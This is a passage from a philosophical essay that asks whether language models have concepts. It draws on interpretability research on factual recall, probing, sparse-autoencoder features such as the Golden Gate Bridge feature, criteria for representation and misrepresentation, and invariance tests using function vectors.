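The first three numbers give the capital and the last three give the language, so the MLP layer only has to select the part that the question is about. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need a length proportional to $R\log N$, and the MLP layer can stay small. A memory with random keys needs a number of weights proportional to $NR$. Part of the saving comes from moving storage elsewhere, because the table of subject vectors now holds the facts.

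They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, and training found this solution. They then froze the trained network and wrote new facts into the subject vectors. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it had learned to select facts from the vectors rather than memorise pairs. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, around 80% of the errors were other facts about the same subject, like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France.

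The evidence from large pretrained models is only correlational so far. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on a public set of facts. The probes predicted the answer from the subject's vector 53–55% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer was right 14–18% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports the older picture of MLP layers as associative memories. It builds one with perpendicular keys and reports that pretrained MLP layers behave similarly on its recall task. Rohweder and colleagues point out that both pictures may be right. Early layers could look up facts and add them to the subject's vector, and later layers could select from it.

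If the key for France is just a label, it stays the same when the capital changes, as a concept should on Shea's account. If the vector contains the capital, it is partly a conception, and learning a new fact about France changes it, but something has to stay the same for it to remain a vector for France. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the feature for Michael Jordan triggers recall of facts about him whenever it is active. Such a feature seems a better candidate for the concept than the whole enriched vector, since it identifies the subject before the model retrieves the facts.

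### Sorting things into categories

An associative memory could store "an apple is a fruit" like any other fact, by giving apples, pears and plums their own keys and the same value, "fruit". But because many subjects share one answer, success is easier and less informative. If a test contains only fruits, a system that always answers "fruit" gets full marks.

This problem appears in Rohweder and colleagues' results. Linear maps did better than expected on relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a landmark is on or the gender of a name. The map for a person's university also did well, but they scored only the first token of each answer, and for 54 of 91 people the model's first token was "University".

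Categories let people infer other properties of the things in them. Someone who learns that a medlar is a fruit can expect it to have seeds, grow on a plant and eventually rot. Even if a memory sorts every item correctly, returning "fruit" for "medlar" supports none of these expectations unless another part of the system takes "fruit" as its input. The memory could also have stored "apple, fruit" and "apple, seeds" as separate pairs. It would then correctly answer that an apple is a fruit and that it has seeds, without inferring the second fact from the first.

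When a "cat" feature leads an MLP layer to recall "mammal" and "furriness", Beckmann and Queloz count this as part of conceptual understanding, because understanding a concept largely consists of mastering its connections to other concepts. They separate these connections, which help to define what a cat is, from factual ones, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco. But on their own account, MLP layers recall both in the same way, so the mechanism doesn't mark "mammal" as part of what it is to be a cat. If recalling "mammal" is conceptual understanding, the reason must be what the model then does with it.

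### Facts that run one way

Our matrix $W$ could map France to Paris but not Paris to France. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit in language models. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had directed a fictional film. Each fact appeared in several phrasings, but the name and the description always came in the same order. When the description had come first in training, the model could complete it with the right name about 97% of the time. Given the name, it almost never produced the description, and it assigned the correct answer no higher probability than a random one.

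They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret than the one for invented facts, because there is much more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the fact was in the prompt, but it had difficulty reversing facts stored in its weights. This failure concerns how training stores information, not whether the model can handle the relation at all. It therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of the person and has only a link from one string of words to another. People also recall things better in the order they learned them. Most of us have a concept of each letter, yet we recite the alphabet much faster forwards than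 backwards.

Several fixes add the missing direction of a fact to the training data. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model write out what follows from the training facts and added this to the training data. Both methods help models answer reversed questions, but a model that has stored "A is B" and "B is A" separately may still not treat them as one fact.

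Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the reversal curse arises because a transformer learns one representation of an entity for reading its name and another for predicting it, and training doesn't tie the two together. If they are right, a France vector taken from the subject of a sentence might not be the vector the model uses when "France" is the answer. A concept should work in both cases, so this would count against calling either vector the concept of France, at least for facts learned in only one direction.

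### Is retrieval enough?

The argument that retrieval is not enough can be put like this:

1. A system could retrieve "Paris" in response to France and be unable to do anything else with its representation of France.
2. To have the concept of France, a system must be able to use its representation of France in more than one way.
3. Therefore, retrieving "Paris" is not sufficient for having the concept of France.

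The matrix $W$ establishes the first premise, since all it does with the France key is look up a capital. We could try to defend retrieval by adding more pairs, for the language, the continent and so on. The extreme case is Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, which has a stored reply for every possible conversation. Blockhead would answer every question about France, but the entries it used could have nothing in common. Counting right answers therefore doesn't show whether the same representation contributes to many of them, which is what matters for the second premise.

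The first premise describes a possible system, but real models differ from it. In the Anthropic experiment, the France vector affected answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Geva and colleagues found that a subject's vector favours many related words before the model selects one. So the argument gives no reason to think that language models lack the concept of France. It means only that naming the correct capital is, by itself, weak evidence that they have it.

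The second premise is easier to dispute, because it follows from defining a concept as something reused in thinking. Someone who thinks having a concept means recognising a thing again could reject it. They would then have to explain why $W$ doesn't have the concept of France, since it responds correctly to the France key every time. They could require a richer kind of recognition, of France in maps, descriptions and different languages, but then the representation has to do more than retrieve one answer from one key.

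On Shea's view, a concept gives access to stored information, so retrieval is part of what a concept does. But something can retrieve information without being able to do the rest. Having a concept also doesn't require retrieving any particular fact. A person who has just heard of a country can wonder where it is before they know anything else about it.

Another objection is to the idea that retrieval is "mere association". Comparative psychologists have traditionally credited animals with cognition only after ruling out associative explanations. Cameron Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and "Mere Association"*, argues that this distinction has become hard to apply because newer psychological models meet the criteria for both cognition and association. For example, pigeons that learn from rewards to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E tend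 to choose B over D, although they have never seen that pair. Models that only strengthen and weaken associations can also produce this behavior, which looks like reasoning.

Buckner wants to reform the distinction rather than abandon it, and his point should make us careful with language models. They consist of weighted connections throughout, so if association ruled out concepts, no experiment on the France vector would be worth doing. The argument above doesn't depend on the distinction, however. $W$ falls short because it can do only one thing with the France key, and a larger network of associations might do much more.

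### Tacit knowledge

Budding argues that some of the mechanisms behind factual recall may amount to tacit knowledge. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who wanted something between having an explicit rule written down and merely behaving as if one had it. Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism accounts for them all.
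- Syntactic structure: those inputs have something in common that brings this mechanism into play.

Two networks could both answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, however we phrase the question. One might have memorised an answer to each phrasing separately, while the other uses a single mechanism for all of them. We can tell them apart by intervening. Changing the shared mechanism alters the answer to every phrasing, whereas changing one memorised answer affects only that phrasing. By this test, the network with the shared mechanism has tacit knowledge of where the tower is and the other doesn't.

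Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition because they represent a word like "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that the representations only need to be close enough for the network to process them alike. Budding cites Meng and colleagues' edits as evidence that some models meet the second condition. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. But Hase and colleagues found that edits also work in other places, so it is uncertain which mechanism the paraphrases share.

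If Budding is right, retrieval in a language model can be much better organised than a list of memorised sentences, but that doesn't give the model a concept. Budding mentions but sets aside the objection that tacit knowledge may have no conceptual content, since people follow rules of grammar without having the concepts needed to state them. The mechanism in Meng and colleagues' experiment unifies different ways of asking about one fact. A concept of the Eiffel Tower would also have to unify different facts, so that the model uses the same representation of the tower for questions about its location and its height.

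## Standing for something: tracking, causal use and error

The small memory in the last section had a key for France only because we decided that (1, 0) should stand for France. Nobody makes that decision for a vector in a trained model, so something else has to explain why the vector stands for France rather than Belgium or nothing. Philosophers usually explain this with three conditions. The vector should track France, meaning that it is active when a text involves France and inactive otherwise. The model should use the vector to produce its answers about France. And it should be possible for the vector to be wrong.

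### Tracking

How well a vector tracks France depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of texts about France in which it is active, and its specificity, which is the share of other texts in which it is inactive. A vector that is active in every text has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, while one that is active only in texts about the Eiffel Tower is highly specific but has low sensitivity, because most texts about France are about other things.

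When a subject is rare, a vector with high sensitivity and specificity can still be active mostly in texts about other subjects. Suppose that 100 texts in a million are about the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a vector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. It will be active in 95 texts about the bridge and in about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in ten of the texts that activate it are about the bridge.

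Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a much lower bar for tracking. The vector only has to carry some mutual information about France:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0$$

Here $R$ is the state of the vector and $z$ is whether the text involves France. $H(R)$ measures our uncertainty about the vector's state, and $H(R \mid z)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once we know $z$. A vector for wine or for the euro would easily pass this test. The measure is also symmetrical, so France carries as much information about the vector as the vector carries about France, yet nobody thinks that France represents the vector. Yetman therefore relies mainly on further conditions about use.

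### Information that the model doesn't use

Suppose a residual stream contains two numbers that are both 1 when the text is about France and 0 when it isn't. To compute the score for "Paris", the next layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0. Both numbers track France perfectly, so a probe trained on either would be right every time. But changing the first number from 1 to 0 lowers the "Paris" score by 3, while changing the second has no effect because the model doesn't use it.

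In a real model we can't see this by looking at the weights. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. Their probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that a powerful enough probe could do this even if the model didn't represent the board. The probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, using rules it learned during its own training.

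Nanda and colleagues (2023) settled the matter with an intervention, which Yetman describes. They changed the activations so that one square switched from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They also found that late in a game the model often computed its next move before it computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. So the same information about the board can drive the model's moves at one stage of the game and be idle at another. (Researchers have also found attention heads that encode a relation without driving the task it belongs to.)

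A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks. Suppose a probe sorts city names by whether the city is in France. We give every city a random label, A or B, that stays the same wherever the city appears, and train a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. We test both probes on new sentences about the same cities. Since the labels mean nothing, the second probe can only do well by memorising which city goes with which label. If the probes score 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, most of the success may be due to memorising. Scores of 95% and 55% would be much better evidence that the model itself separates French cities from others.

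Researchers usually keep probes small and linear, because the model's own layers could compute anything such a probe can. A successful probe of this kind shows that the model could use the information, but not that it does. The restriction also means that a failed probe proves little. Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to read off black and white squares, but Nanda and colleagues succeeded with linear ones by using the labels "mine" and "yours" instead. With the black and white labels alone, a linear probe would have suggested that the model had no information about the board.

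Probes can also pick up something that only correlates with the property of interest. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) trained probes to separate true from false statements in the activations of LLaMA 30B, with accuracies between 72% and 97%. When they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses later work that suggests why. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, a general one for truth and another that is sensitive to negation. Suppose that true statements score +1 on both directions and false ones −1, but that negation reverses the sign on the second. A probe that adds the two scores gets +2 for true ordinary statements and −2 for false ones, but it gets 0 for every negated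 statement and so can't tell which of those are true.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream about halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One of these is the best-known candidate for a concept in a language model. It was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether by name or by a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", and in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

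These examples show that the feature is sensitive to the bridge, but as Beckmann and Queloz note, a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to them. To check specificity, Templeton and colleagues sampled passages at different levels of activation and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each passage fitted the label. The strongest activations were almost all on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker activations also occurred for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

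This is good evidence about what the feature's strongest activations have in common. It doesn't measure the feature's sensitivity, because a list of passages that activated the feature leaves out any passages about the bridge that didn't. It also doesn't settle how to interpret weak activations. If a text about another suspension bridge activates the feature slightly, the activation might be a small error, or its strength might represent how closely the text relates to the Golden Gate Bridge.

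They then tested whether the feature affects the output by clamping it, that is, fixing its activation at a chosen value whatever the input. The unmodified model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it had none because it was an artificial intelligence. With the feature clamped to ten times its highest normal value, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. It also brought conversations on any other subject back to the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a short time, under the name Golden Gate Claude. Clamping other features had similar effects. The unmodified model named physics as the most interesting science, but it named neuroscience when a feature for brain sciences was clamped to a high value.

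Later results for sparse autoencoders have been less favorable. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built from autoencoder features with ordinary probes and found no consistent advantage, even when training data were scarce or noisy. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and made its research on the method a lower priority. Results for steering have also been mixed. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended.

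Goldstein and Levinstein point out that autoencoders have the advantage of working without labels. The features come from the structure of the model's activations, so researchers are less likely to find only the categories they were looking for. I think this answers the worry about "black" and "white" better than the worry about use, since an autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole activation, including any part that later layers don't use.

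### Turning a vector up too far

Beckmann and Queloz conclude from the clamping that the feature is a lever which the system "actively exploits" to generate its output. The experiment does show that changing the feature changes the output. It is less clear whether the model exploits the feature in ordinary processing, because the researchers clamped it at ten times its maximum, a level it never reached on the texts they measured.

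One problem is interference. Suppose the bridge feature normally reaches a strength of 3, and its direction overlaps slightly with a direction for San Francisco, so that a tenth of any activity spills over. At normal strength the spillover is 0.3, which later layers may well ignore. With the feature clamped to 30, the spillover is 3, as strong as if the text were about San Francisco. The same happens with every other direction the feature overlaps. The change in the output may be due to dozens of neighbouring directions at once, and the researcher can't tell which.

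Making a vector very long also weakens the rest of the activation, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. This might be why the clamped model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A speaker who has the concept of the bridge would normally use it to deny being the bridge. The model's behavior looks more like losing access to every other concept than like applying this one.

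Smaller interventions are more informative. Researchers can set the feature to a level that real texts about the bridge produce. They can also remove it and check whether the model gets worse at answering questions about the bridge but not about other things. The exchange of the France and China vectors was closer to this, because it used amounts measured in the model's activity.

Even a moderate intervention can be hard to interpret. The vector may have played a part even if the output doesn't change, since the model may compute the same thing in two ways. Yetman compares this to a house that is struck by lightning during a kitchen fire, when either one alone would have burned it down. A change in the output may also be due to something else that the same activations carry. If removing the information about France makes a model worse at naming capitals, we need to know that we haven't also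 removed the information that the question is about capitals. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes checking that, after an intervention on one property, probes for other properties still give roughly the same predictions as before.

### Three sets of criteria

Harding was among the first to turn philosophical conditions on representation into tests for language models. On Harding's account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the rest of the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test for the information with probes and for its use with interventions.

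Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a vector to represent France. The vector carries information about France, the model can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour to do with France, and the vector plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto illustrates why one might want all four. The map carries information about the streets, but if its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, that information would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink because nothing its owner does depends on that information. Yetman is neutral on whether the conditions are necessary, so a vector that fails one of them might still be a representation.

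Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from structure instead of correlation. In a rat's brain, certain cells are active in certain places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The relations among the cells therefore match the relations among the places, and in some models of route planning the brain uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal. Williams points out that such matches are everywhere, since almost any set of things can be paired with another so that some relation is preserved. A match counts as representation only if the system exploits it and this explains the system's success at a task.

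The three accounts agree that the model has to use what the researcher has found, and that a probe or a striking picture of activation space is not enough. They differ over whether representation requires success, which Yetman denies. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to say that they have no map. Similarly, if we trained a model to always answer with the capital of a neighbouring country, its France vector could still represent France, and the model would need that vector to select the right neighbour. To say that this vector represents France, Williams would have to find a task at which the model succeeds, such as the one we trained it to do.

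Yetman is right that a representation doesn't have to lead to success every time, but Yetman's four conditions don't settle when a vector is wrong. If a vector is active in texts about France and in some texts about Belgium, and the model uses it in both, all four conditions could hold for "France" and also for "France or Belgium". Harding's third condition rules this out by requiring that error be possible. Williams gets much the same result by linking representation to success, since a map that doesn't match the streets explains why its user goes wrong. To decide whether a vector counts as a concept, we need something like this requirement in addition to Yetman's four conditions.

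Yetman's notion of robust behaviour also depends on which situations we test. The language model BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly by answering yes when the second sentence was made up of words from the first. This shortcut works on common test sets, but BERT failed on a test set designed to make it unreliable. A vector for shared words would count as enabling robust behaviour on the common test sets but not on the other one, so we have to specify the range of texts before we can say whether a vector qualifies.

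### France, or the word "France"?

Even if a vector tracks something and the model uses the vector, it might track the word "France" rather than the country. Text-only models never encounter the country itself. Bender and Koller (2020) made this point by imagining a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns which messages tend to follow which. They argued that it could learn to imitate one of the islanders without knowing what a coconut is.

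Some vectors in language models match patterns in the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the vectors for colour words have some of the same similarities and differences as the colours themselves, so that terms for similar colours have similar vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found directions along which activity reflects the order of historical events. Williams cautions that such a match does not by itself show that a model represents the world. The match could be a coincidence, or it could exist because the vectors match a pattern in the text, which in turn matches the world. If people write about violet and purple in similar sentences, a model that only keeps track of sentences will put the two words close together. Williams considers it a serious possibility that language models represent the world, but thinks that showing this would require evidence that the match with the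 world, and not just the match with the text, explains the model's success.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. Cats cause people to write about cats, and these texts cause the activations in the model, so a causal chain links cats to the activations. They also observe that a barometer represents an approaching storm even though the storm doesn't cause its reading, since falling air pressure causes both. Responding to a similar suggestion, Williams says that words are often far from the things they refer to. People write about France from Australia, and about countries that no longer exist.

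Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that the answer depends on the concept. The structure of a model's vectors might be enough to fix the meaning of colour words. A proper name refers to something because somebody introduced the name and others picked it up from them, which is why a man called James doesn't have to fit any description of a James. France would then be one of the easier cases. The model learned the name from people who used it for the country, and its vector could inherit that reference even if much of what it says about the country is false. (On inferential accounts of meaning, the vector's connections to other representations would settle at least part of its meaning, without any contact with France.)

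### How a vector could be wrong

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the example of a mule painted to look like a zebra. A zoo visitor who sees the mule and thinks "zebra" has made a mistake. But if a concept stood for whatever activates it, the visitor's concept would stand for painted mules as well as zebras, and the visitor would be right. Fodor's solution was that painted mules activate the concept only because zebras do, and not the other way round. If zebras didn't make people think "zebra", painted mules wouldn't either.

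Others appeal to functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, because that is why animals have hearts, and a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function. Toads have brain cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, because toads with such cells caught more flies. If a toad snaps at something other than a fly because these cells fired, on this view it has misrepresented what was in front of it. To say that a state is mistaken, we need to know what it is for as well as what activates it.

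Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training gives language models functions in this sense. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions less wrong. Suppose that some weights make a vector active in texts about France, and that training kept them because this improved predictions in those texts. The vector's function would then be to track France, and it would fail at this if it became active in a text about Belgium. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same argument. They note that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, but they don't think this difference from evolution matters, because both processes keep what works.

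By this argument, some states of a model have functions, but a given vector may not have one, because training also produces by-products. A heart makes a thumping noise, for example, but making that noise isn't its function. Similarly, a vector that a researcher picks out might be active in texts about France only because of interference. We can get some evidence by removing the vector and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting those texts. Better still, we could repeat the test on copies saved during training, to see whether the vector was useful while the weights were settling.

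The exact function is also hard to identify. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the toad's cells represent flies or small, dark, moving things. The same question about a France vector is harder, because training rewards a model for predicting text. The vector's function could be to track texts that continue in French-related ways, and then a text about Belgium that mentions wine and Parisian fashion might activate it correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can represent the world as a means of predicting text. This is plausible, since a text about France depends on facts about France, but it needs to be shown for each vector.

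Søgaard objects to a related view, which he also attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière, that language models come to refer to things only through training on human feedback. If a model were already so good that the feedback changed none of its weights, this view would imply that its words and vectors referred to nothing before the training and to something afterwards, although the model had not changed. People often copy and back up models, so the same vector might refer to France in a trained copy and to nothing in an untrained one.

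This objection has less force against the argument about error. Both models went through the original training on text and have their weights because of it, so they share whatever functions that training gave them, just as a printed copy of a map inherits the purpose of the original. A random process could still produce the same weights without any training. On the functional view, the resulting model's France vector couldn't be wrong about anything. That sounds odd, but we accept something like it for banknotes, where a perfect forgery is still a forgery because of where it came from.

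Hlobil (2015), whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, gives a less demanding account of error, which requires only that other people can assess the use of a concept as correct or incorrect. Models clearly meet this condition, but so does a thermometer, and few people would say that a thermometer has the concept of temperature.

Experiments can at least show whether a wrong vector leads to the errors we would expect from what it supposedly represents. When researchers changed one square in Othello-GPT's representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. The false representation explains the illegal moves. Golden Gate Claude is a weaker example because it misapplied the bridge's name to itself when researchers had forced the feature to an abnormal level. A mistake the model made without intervention would be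 more convincing. For example, a text about Brussels might activate the France vector, and the model might then give Paris as the country's capital. If turning the vector down corrected the answer, we would have good reason to say that the vector had misrepresented the text.

### Noticing a mistake

In all of these cases, an outside observer identifies the error. To distinguish having a concept from merely being able to sort things, Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, writing about animals, proposed that an animal with a concept should be able to detect some of its own sorting errors. Ants show why one might want this requirement. They carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which dead ants give off, though the behavior looks like a grasp of death. If an experimenter dabs the acid on a live ant, the others will carry it away, and its struggling does not make them stop.

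During training, the training procedure, rather than the model itself, corrects a language model's errors by comparing its predictions with the actual text and adjusting the weights. The weights are usually fixed afterwards, so the model would have to detect any errors while processing a text. It might treat a story set in a French-speaking city as a story about France, then switch on reading that the characters are on their way to the Belgian parliament. Activating a Belgium vector at that point would not be enough to meet Allen and Hauser's demand. Something in the model would also have to register that the France vector had been wrong, for instance by leading it to withdraw an earlier statement about the French president.

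Lindsey's experiment with injected words comes fairly close, since the model sometimes noticed a vector that didn't belong. But noticing an unusual activation is different from noticing that a text isn't about France.

Allen and Hauser's demand seems better suited as evidence for a concept than as a requirement. The patient who is wrong about arthritis may never notice it without a doctor's help, and still has the concept. But they ask only that a thinker detect some errors, and one who could never notice any, whatever happened next, would be a lot like the ants. Functions make it possible for a vector to be wrong, but they don't settle whether the error makes any difference to the model. For a concept that thinking is supposed to reuse, whether errors make a difference matters more than whether they are possible.

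### Is the inside of the model the right place to look?

Friedman and Duede think researchers work in the wrong order when they attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Researchers list the features a belief should have, find an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has beliefs. Friedman and Duede consider this method too fragile, because other hypotheses fit the same internal evidence. They are not writing about concepts, but their objection applies to concepts too.

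One of these is acceptance, which guides behaviour and has to be fairly consistent, as belief does. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. We tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. The lawyer drops the assumption at home, but would keep a belief until new evidence came in. A probe trained on labelled sentences cannot make this distinction, and a direction that seems to represent truth might equally represent what most experts believe. Similarly, a concept vector that seems to stand for France might stand for the country the user expects to hear about, and nearly every test that interpretability researchers have tried would give the same result in either case.

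The same finding about a model's internals can support opposite conclusions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, features for several possible last words may influence the line, including words it doesn't end up using. Williams took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan in reserve and let it shape how they carry out the first. They compare studying such features in isolation to studying an ostrich feather and hoping to discover flight. They argue that we should start from what the model does across many kinds of conversation and use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false.

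Yetman's example of a driver called Maha can serve as a reply. Maha usually drives home by a memorised route, but one day she has to fetch her children from school on the way, and she manages it. She may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every road in turn or followed a rule about right turns that happens to work in her town. If she had failed, she might still have had an excellent map but met with roadworks. Her behaviour alone doesn't settle whether she has a map, just as Blockhead's correct answers, which are stored replies, wouldn't show that one representation underlies them.

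Friedman and Duede could answer that more varied tests would expose Maha's rule about right turns, since it would fail in another town. But an intervention can also expose such a rule, often more directly, and it is itself a behavioural test, because researchers change the vector and see what the model then does. The method Friedman and Duede criticise most is probing, whose results don't take the model's behaviour into account.

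Friedman and Duede's own examples of good practice also answer different questions. In one, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions on subjects such as single-use plastics and observed which utensils they chose, then had them read or debate and tested them again. Both the opinions and the choices shifted. Friedman and Duede say that we can state this result without supposing that the models have beliefs. Avoiding that assumption is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it doesn't help establish what a vector stands for.

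The objection still shows that more testing is needed. Exchanging the France and China vectors changed the answers to three short, similar factual questions. A vector for "the country this question is about" might have passed all three tests. To rule that out, researchers would have to exchange the same two vectors in a recipe, in an argument about nuclear power and in a conversation in Chinese, and find each time that the model continues as if the text had been about the other country.

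## Staying the same across wording, language and task format

Exchanging the France and China vectors in a recipe or a Chinese conversation would work only if the model uses the same two vectors there. A model could instead represent France with one vector in English texts and an unrelated one in Chinese texts. Each might track France, affect the answers and be capable of error in its own language, but many researchers also expect a concept to stay the same across contexts. The Bau Lab's *Week 0*, course notes from an interpretability group at Northeastern University, describes concepts as invariants, structures whose role stays the same when the language, phrasing or context changes.

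In 2025 Opiełka and colleagues wrote this condition as an equation:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

Here $x$ is a text that involves the concept, $T$ is a set of changes that preserve the meaning, such as translation, and $f(x)$ is the model's representation of the concept. A whole activation vector can't satisfy this condition, because it also encodes the language of the text, which the model needs to reply in the same language. Researchers therefore look for a part of the activations that stays roughly the same under these changes. They usually compare its values across texts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

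Invariance is a requirement because a concept is supposed to be reusable. If the English and Chinese vectors for France were perpendicular, weights that responded to one would not respond to the other, and the model would have to learn what to do with each separately. It would still have concepts of France, but two of them, just as someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens has two concepts of one man and can think with both. But if the vector changed with every trivial rewording, the model would have no vector to reuse.

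Invariance is not enough to make a vector count as a concept. A vector that is the same for every text is invariant, so the vector must also change when the meaning does. A lookup table that gives "France", "Frankreich" and "Francia" the number 17, and the three words for China the number 18, meets both requirements but can't do anything else with the numbers. A vector inside a model could also meet both requirements without the model using it for anything.

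### Function vectors

Most experiments on invariance have used relations, such as being the opposite of something, because a prompt can convey a relation through examples alone. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model continues with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. This is called in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced it to a small number of attention heads:

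1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on corrupted prompts, whose examples no longer share a relation, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. Replace one head's output in the corrupted run with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Do this for every head, select the heads with the largest effects across tasks, and add up their average outputs.

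The sum is the function vector for that task. With $\tilde p$ for a corrupted prompt, $y$ for the right answer and $\bar a$ for the average output of head $a$, the causal indirect effect in step 3 is

$$\text{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If "dirty" has a probability of 3% in the corrupted run and 15% after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.12. Todd and colleagues selected ten heads in GPT-J this way. Adding the function vector for antonyms while a model processes "fast:" can make it answer "slow", even with no examples in the prompt.

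Hendel, Geva and Globerson made much the same discovery at the same time. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later scored heads on 37 tasks and argued that models learn from examples mainly through the function-vector heads. A function vector looks like a promising candidate for the concept of an antonym because it applies to words that weren't among the examples and has an effect in prompts other than the ones it came from.

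### Choosing heads by similarity

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same when the format of the question changes. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. They gave 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format, to two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

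They selected attention heads in two ways. The first was the causal method, with the effect averaged over the corrupted prompts $\tilde P_d$ for each dataset $d$ (one relation in one format), and then over the set $D$ of datasets:

$$\text{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|}\sum_{\tilde p\in \tilde P_d}\text{CIE}(a,\tilde p)$$

The second method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience and ignores the model's answers. For each head, it computes the cosine similarity between the head's outputs on every pair of prompts. It then compares these similarities with a table that has a 1 for every pair of prompts about the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two:

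$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a) = \rho\,(\text{similarities}_a,\ \text{same relation})$$

Suppose we have an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt about antonyms, and one of each about categories. These four prompts form six pairs, and in two of the pairs both prompts are about the same relation. A head whose outputs have a similarity of 0.8 within those two pairs and 0.2 within the other four scores 1. A head that responds only to the format, giving similar outputs for the two open-ended prompts and for the two multiple-choice prompts, scores −0.5.

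A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest causal effects. Opiełka and colleagues use the name "concept vector" for the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest similarity scores. "Format-stable concept vector" is a more cautious name, since the method selects for stability and doesn't establish whether the result is a concept.

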